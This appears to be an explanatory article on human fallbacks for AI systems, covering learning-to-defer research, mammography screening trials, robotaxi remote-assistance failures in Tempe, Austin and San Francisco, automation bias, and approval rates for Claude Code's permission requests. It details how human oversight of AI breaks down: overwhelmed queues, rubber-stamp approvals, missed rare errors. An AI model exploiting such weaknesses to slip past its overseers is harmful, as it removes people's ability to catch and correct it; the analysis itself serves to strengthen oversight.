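For every 1,000 pictures, the jointly trained system made 12 fewer errors than the separately trained one but needed about 280 more reviews. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the jointly trained system would cost slightly more overall (about 6,100 against 5,900). Its training loss included no penalty for reviews, so it was not trained to limit them.

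A classifier and a reviewer can treat groups more unequally together than either does alone. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets as offensive or hateful more often if they were in African-American English. The gap in false-positive rates was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 points for a simulated reviewer. When a comparison of confidence scores decided which of them handled each tweet, the gap for the whole system was 45 points, which testing the two separately would not have revealed. Joint training did not reduce this gap significantly.

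Learned deferral rules can adapt to a reviewer who is more accurate on some cases than others. Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then reversed 30% of its predictions about younger defendants. The rule learned to defer more often on older defendants. Although the decision-maker was less accurate than the model overall, the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. The size of the gain is weak evidence about real courts, because the simulated decision-maker's inputs included which defendants had reoffended violently, which was part of the outcome it was predicting.

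A rule fitted to one reviewer can be wrong for the next. If a reviewer who errs on 10% of cases replaces one who errs on 4%, the threshold in the opening example should fall from 91% to 85%. Until someone measures the new error rate, the system will keep sending cases at 88% confidence to a person, at an average cost of 15, when deciding them itself would cost 12. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people's mistakes tend to follow common patterns. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that adapt during use.

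### CoDoC and past medical scans

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial diagnostic system. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic system unchanged and adds a small deferral model whose only input is the system's confidence score. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

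CoDoC's deferral model learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better, using a weight that sets how much missed disease matters relative to false alarms. It smooths these estimates because a few cases at one score are weak evidence. At scores where the clinicians did better, CoDoC defers to clinicians, who make the diagnosis without the AI.

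The researchers tested CoDoC on existing records, including mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom a method flags, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

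| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Deferring to double reading gave better results than either the AI or the radiologists alone, and it needed a third of the usual readings. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, or by about a fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 25%. The version with a single radiologist is less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In their statistical test, they counted a loss of less than 5 points as no worse.

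In a US dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half the readings. However, the test set contained only about 30 examinations that showed cancer, so one missed case would change sensitivity by about 3 points.

Deferring cases to a person doesn't always help, as tests on chest X-rays from Bangladesh show. Five commercial systems and a group of radiologists had assessed 23,954 people for signs of tuberculosis, and all five systems did better than the radiologists. Even so, CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points by deferring about a quarter to a third of cases, but it didn't improve the best two. To check whether a better rule would help those two, the researchers fitted very flexible rules directly to the test data, which would normally exaggerate performance. These rules still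 produced almost no gain, so the two systems' scores gave little indication of when a radiologist would do better.

These simulations used decisions that radiologists had already made in their ordinary work. Radiologists might read cases differently if they received only those that an AI referred to them, and the authors call for prospective studies. Google funded the research and employed most of the authors.

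### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI to allocate radiologists' time during actual screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas.

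The score estimates the risk of cancer, not the chance that the AI is wrong, so an examination with an obvious tumour would also get a 10. MASAI therefore gave extra attention to the women most likely to have cancer, which is a different policy from sending a person the cases where the AI's output is uncertain.

The figures on cancers found and workload come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), add figures on *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

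| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

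AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard, but not that it reduces interval cancers.

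The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which appear later. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than in the other group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might safely have been left until the next screening, or might never have caused harm, and these results can't show how many.

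MASAI didn't test full automation, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It also can't separate the effect of allocating readings from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without a reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as standard reading in that trial (confidence interval 93% to 104%).

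### When a person decides every case

Many systems show a person the AI's suggestion on every case and leave the decision to them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

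The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a set of experiments that shared the same design show this contrast.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
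| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) analyses a related difficulty in choosing which cases to hand to a machine. If two kinds of case look the same to people, they can't keep one kind and hand over the other, even if the machine is good at only one.

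The meta-analysis hardly tested selective deferral, so it doesn't refute it. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so they could overrule it when it was right. Under selective deferral, people never see most of the cases that the AI gets right. Suppose a deferral rule could pick out a tenth of the hotel reviews, and on those the AI was right 50% of the time and people 70%. Sending people only those reviews would raise overall accuracy from 73% to 75%, whereas letting them decide every case lowered it to 69%.

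The results don't show that selective deferral works, either. Only three of the experiments divided parts of a task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. Most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which can understate the value of a person who prevents a few very serious errors.

### Newer evidence with language models

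The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and summarise experiments. The October version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Better models have therefore not removed the problem, at least in the experiments published so far.

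Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This is consistent with selective deferral, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

Part of the difficulty may be that participants seldom learn whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the earlier meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined performance when participants received feedback on outcomes, and with worse performance when they did not. The same may apply to reviewers who handle deferred cases, because without feedback they can't learn which of the AI's suggestions to distrust.

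Conversation with a language model can produce better results than fixed advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5% right alone, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, they estimate that working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and with Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

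The researchers applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and explanations but couldn't ask the AI anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Those who saw the advice achieved only 21–38% of the improvement they would have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

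A good deferral rule sends people the cases on which the AI is most likely to be wrong, so showing reviewers its fixed advice is more likely to mislead them on these cases than on ordinary ones. CoDoC avoids this by having clinicians decide without the AI. A conversation with the AI might help reviewers more than no advice, but Riedl and Weidmann did not test such conversations on cases selected because the model was likely to fail.

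A reviewer's value also depends on whether they have information the model lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on information they already have, and so count that information twice. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with such a person's help. This happens as soon as the AI becomes better than the person if the two have mostly the same information, and later if the person has more information of their own.

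A developer who installs a better model therefore has to measure again which cases have better results with human review, even if the reviewers are the same. The old deferral rule could send reviewers cases that the new model gets right more often than they do.

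## How human fallbacks perform in operation

A human fallback works only if the system detects that it needs help and waits somewhere safe, and a person is free to answer, understands the situation and gets the answer right. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars meets 1,000 situations that it can't handle alone. The cars detect 90% of them, people answer 95% of the resulting requests in time, and 98% of those answers are right. Then 100 situations go undetected, 45 get a late answer and 17 get a wrong one, so the fallback fails 162 times. Staff who always answered correctly would prevent only 17 of those failures.

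Companies don't publish failure rates for human fallbacks in real fleets. Most of the evidence comes from investigations of single incidents, which show how a fallback can fail but not how often it does.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fallback was continuous supervision by a safety driver behind the wheel.

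The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software then kept changing its label for her, with labels including "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking system, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the software did not treat them as a reason to slow down or alert the driver.

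The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the driver about 0.2 seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels less than 4 metres in that time. Nobody can respond to an alert that late, so the driver could have prevented the crash only by already watching the road.

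The safety driver in the Uber test car that hit a pedestrian was watching a video on a mobile device, Fortune (2019) reports. The NTSB report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had also weakened the fallback less than five months earlier by cutting the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

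### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, the car detected the problem, stopped and requested help, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a school bus was picking up children in clear weather and daylight, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

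Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), the report of a US Senate inquiry, raises two possible explanations, that the agent lacked a US driving licence or that a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture. Neither looks strong, because the agent worked in the United States, where Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms stayed out throughout. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it combines the questions of whether the vehicle is a school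 bus and whether its signals are active. Seeing four drivers pass the bus may also have led the agent to think it was not loading.

All seven companies in the inquiry said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo says its software rejects a suggested path if conditions make it unsafe. Such a check can stop a car from driving into a cyclist, but it is less useful when an agent supplies a fact that the car couldn't establish itself. If the agent says the signals are off and the road ahead is clear, the car has little basis for rejecting the advice.

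Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, reports a similar error in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. A remote assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had the right of way, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman argues that anyone whose input can cause a crash is sharing in the driving, even if the company calls the job assistance.

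A wrong "yes" about a school bus makes the car wait a little longer, while a wrong "no" sends it past children. A company could therefore require two agents to agree on "no" before the car moves. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each agent's errors come from misleading pictures that would fool anyone, both will be wrong about once in 200 cases. Adding the second agent then only halves the error rate, unless that agent gets a different view.

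### Whether the fix worked

Some of Waymo's school bus violations came from a software fault rather than remote advice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault, which appeared in a release from August 2025. Cars that had slowed or stopped for a bus sometimes drove on to get out of the way, because the software had classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025.

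A year later, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether that update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but citations depend on someone catching the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras for this purpose, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

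Koopman also criticises Waymo for refusing a request from Austin's school district to keep its cars off the road while buses were running. Withdrawing the cars during those hours would have protected the children without relying on either the software or the agents. A regulator can also force cars off the road, as California did on its freeways in November 2026.

### The San Francisco blackout

A human fallback can also fail because too many requests arrive at once, even if everyone in it does the job well. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

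Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. The cars wait for an answer, so some stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the 1,593 figure doesn't measure how often cars got stuck at dark signals. The figure counts stops, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both mistakenly refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars.

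*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a stalled Waymo car. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., including one that lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says its staff were too busy to record every incident.

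Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours of the outage, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic. That car may have stopped for another reason. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service prevents new trips but doesn't remove the cars already on the road.

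Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. It is sensible for one car to stop and request help at a dark traffic signal, but when hundreds do so at once, there aren't enough staff to help them all. The earlier risk estimates assumed that unusual events were independent, and staffing plans based on that assumption also fail when it is wrong.

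### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds, the fleet sends 500 requests an hour. These take 15,000 seconds of work, so about 4.2 agents are busy on average.

The fleet needs more than that because requests arrive unevenly. The table uses A. K. Erlang's standard formula from telephone engineering, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary.

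| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 7% | Under 1 second |

Eight agents are enough on an ordinary day. If a blackout makes each of the 1,000 cars request help every five minutes, the fleet sends 12,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 100 agents busy. Eight agents can answer only 960 an hour, so more than 900 cars are waiting within five minutes. From then on, each car drives for about five minutes after an answer and then waits almost an hour for the next one.

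In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout had asked for help every five minutes, and each request had taken 30 seconds, they would have occupied 83 agents, more than Waymo had on duty. Waymo hasn't published its actual request rates, so this calculation shows only that a plausible surge in one city could overwhelm a worldwide team.

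The order in which agents answer requests also affects delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. If an agent clears a car at the back of such a line, it still can't move until someone clears the one in front. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Waymo has since introduced a way to rank problems by urgency, according to SFCTA.

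### Asking less often

Hiring 100 agents for a fleet that usually needs eight would be expensive, so the obvious alternative is to reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This could make the cars less safe, depending on how it works.

Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that a car's cameras fail to see a working light once in 500 times. When the car sees no light, the probability that the signal is really dark is

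0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002) ≈ 33%.

The car should ask, because the light may well be red. In a blackout that has turned off 90% of the signals, the probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.002) ≈ 99.98%.

The car can now treat the junction as a four-way stop without help, even though its threshold for requesting help hasn't changed, because the blackout information removes most of the uncertainty. This becomes dangerous when the power returns but the map still shows a blackout. The car would then put the probability that a signal is dark near 100%, when the true probability is back to 33%.

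Lowering the threshold would also reduce requests, but it would cause more errors. Koopman warns that measuring how often cars ask for help reduces safety if it pressures developers to lower that number. A car that fails to ask may do something dangerous, while an unnecessary request usually wastes only time and money.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who led the Senate inquiry, that its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to and resolve the vast majority of them on their own before an agent replies. If so, many requests are unnecessary and the company could drop them at little risk. The best evidence would be how often an agent's answer changes what the car does. Suppose agents change the car's plan in 50 of every 10,000 requests. Removing 9,000 of those requests at random would lose about 45 of the 50 changes. If an update removed 9,000 and lost only two, the cars would have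 become better at judging when they need help. Markey asked for the proportion of requests that alter a car's plan, but Waymo declined to give it, calling such data trade secrets.

### What the Senate inquiry found

None of the seven companies would say how often its remote operators step in. Waymo's agents give advice but do not steer, while Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

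The inquiry's report treats these delays as a serious risk, but it cites research on remote driving, which found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. The report acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. In the blackout, the cars waited minutes because too few agents were free, and network delays of a fraction of a second made no difference. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the location of its agents had played no part.

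The distribution of waiting times would be more useful than the average, which Waymo gives as "a matter of seconds", because the cars that wait longest are the ones that block ambulances. If 99% of requests get a reply in 5 seconds and 1% wait ten minutes, the average is still only 11 seconds.

Regulators have begun to limit response times. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency services can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law covers calls from firefighters and dispatchers, but not requests from the cars. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that, after further traffic jams on 4 July, the city's mayor supported a federal bill on how driverless cars deal with emergency services. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During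 Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says she wants federal rules to go further and require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

Even a well-staffed fallback depends on people doing work they find difficult. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. She also cited research showing that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The Tempe driver had been on the road for about 19 minutes when the car crashed. Watching a video is different from a lapse in attention, but having almost nothing to do makes both more likely.

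People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a reviewer checked 10,000 outputs, 100 of which were wrong, a 30% miss rate would let 30 errors through, while a 7% rate would let through seven. Selective deferral may help because it removes most of the easy cases, so errors are more common among the cases a reviewer sees than among those seen by a supervisor who watches everything.

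Automation bias makes the problem worse when the machine gives an answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings supposedly suggested by an AI. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
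| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so all three groups would have scored about equally on a test with only correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Accuracy was 36 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. Some of that difference may be because the wrong suggestions fell on harder cases, but it is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

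The Austin error doesn't fit this pattern well. The car had correctly stopped, and the agent's answer made it continue. Training agents to distrust the machine would not have prevented that mistake.

Skills can also fade while a machine does the work. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10).

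The doctors were experienced, so the drop suggests that even skilled staff may not take over smoothly when a system fails. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have used the AI for particular kinds of patient. It also involved only 19 doctors and can't show whether their skill would have recovered with practice. Remote agents who never drive the cars they advise may lose skill in a similar way, though nobody has measured this.

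### When a software agent asks

Software agents also have to choose between asking the user and carrying on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can stop during a task to ask a question, and by default it requests permission before many of its actions. According to usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

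Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from answering approval requests to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This saves time, but they have to notice errors without being asked to check.

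These figures measure how often Claude Code asked, not whether it asked at the right moments. An agent could ask many questions about style and still delete the wrong file without asking. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, or users may be approving them without reading. If one request in 1,000 would cause damage, a user could reject 7% of requests over minor preferences and still approve every damaging one. To tell careful users from careless ones, a tester would have to include some requests known to be harmful and count how many each user approves.

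### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard the system's output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

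The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but a postponement agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, which the EU covers through its vehicle approval rules. Article 14 sets no limit on how often an overseer may be wrong or how long a system may wait for one, so a company could give someone a stop button and still have a fallback that fails often.

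### Building a better fallback

A system needs something safe to do while it waits for a person to answer, and what is safe depends on where it is. A car should stay still in front of a school bus, but not in the middle of a dark junction. Smith has argued for years that industry standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not may not count as Level 4, because it depends on a person to get it out of trouble. A car that expects to need help at a junction could ask before it arrives, and pull over if it gets no reply within a set time.

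Spare capacity has to cover events that affect many cars at once. Running several centres, as Waymo does in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, protects against a power cut at one of them, but doesn't help if all of them are busy with the same blackout. In December, Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of a surge in requests about dark traffic signals to suspend its service. It now has an automatic alert for such surges. In the example with 1,000 cars, the queue fills in five minutes, which is too soon for a manager to call a meeting about the alert. The alert would have to trigger an immediate response, such as keeping idle cars parked and sending others around the affected area.

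The person who answers also needs enough time and information. Koopman estimates that someone taking over in a confusing emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand what is happening. Waymo's agents usually reply within seconds, and the company judges them partly on how quickly they handle requests. Judging them on speed may be fine when they are checking whether a car is empty, but it is risky when they are answering questions about school buses. A recording of the seconds before the car stopped would help an agent see whether the bus had just put out its stop arms.

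The form of the question also matters. A prompt that accepts only "yes" or "no" forces a choice, much as softmax does for a classifier. A third option, "can't tell", would let the agent abstain, and the car would stay where it was or pass the question to someone with a better view. Separate questions about the type of vehicle and its lights would also show which part the agent had got wrong.

Checking a sample of past answers is a slow way to find rare mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and a team leader reviews 100 a week, the leader will find a mistake about once every ten weeks. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. It could also slip such recordings into their ordinary work, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. No car would act on the replies, and the company would know the right answers. The agents would also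 see rare situations more often, which might make them better at spotting real ones.

Suppose the company adds 120 tests a day to the 12,000 daily requests from the fleet of 1,000 cars. The team would answer 300 tests in two and a half days. If all the answers were right, the company could be 95% confident that the team's error rate on such cases was below 1%. With eight agents on each of three shifts, each agent would get five tests a day and need 60 working days to answer 300.

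Individual tests can't show how the team would cope with a surge in requests. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to make companies rehearse emergencies with the city, on paper and, if the city asks, on the road. Waymo could test this itself by replaying the 20 December requests to the number of agents who work on an ordinary Saturday and measuring how long the last car waits.
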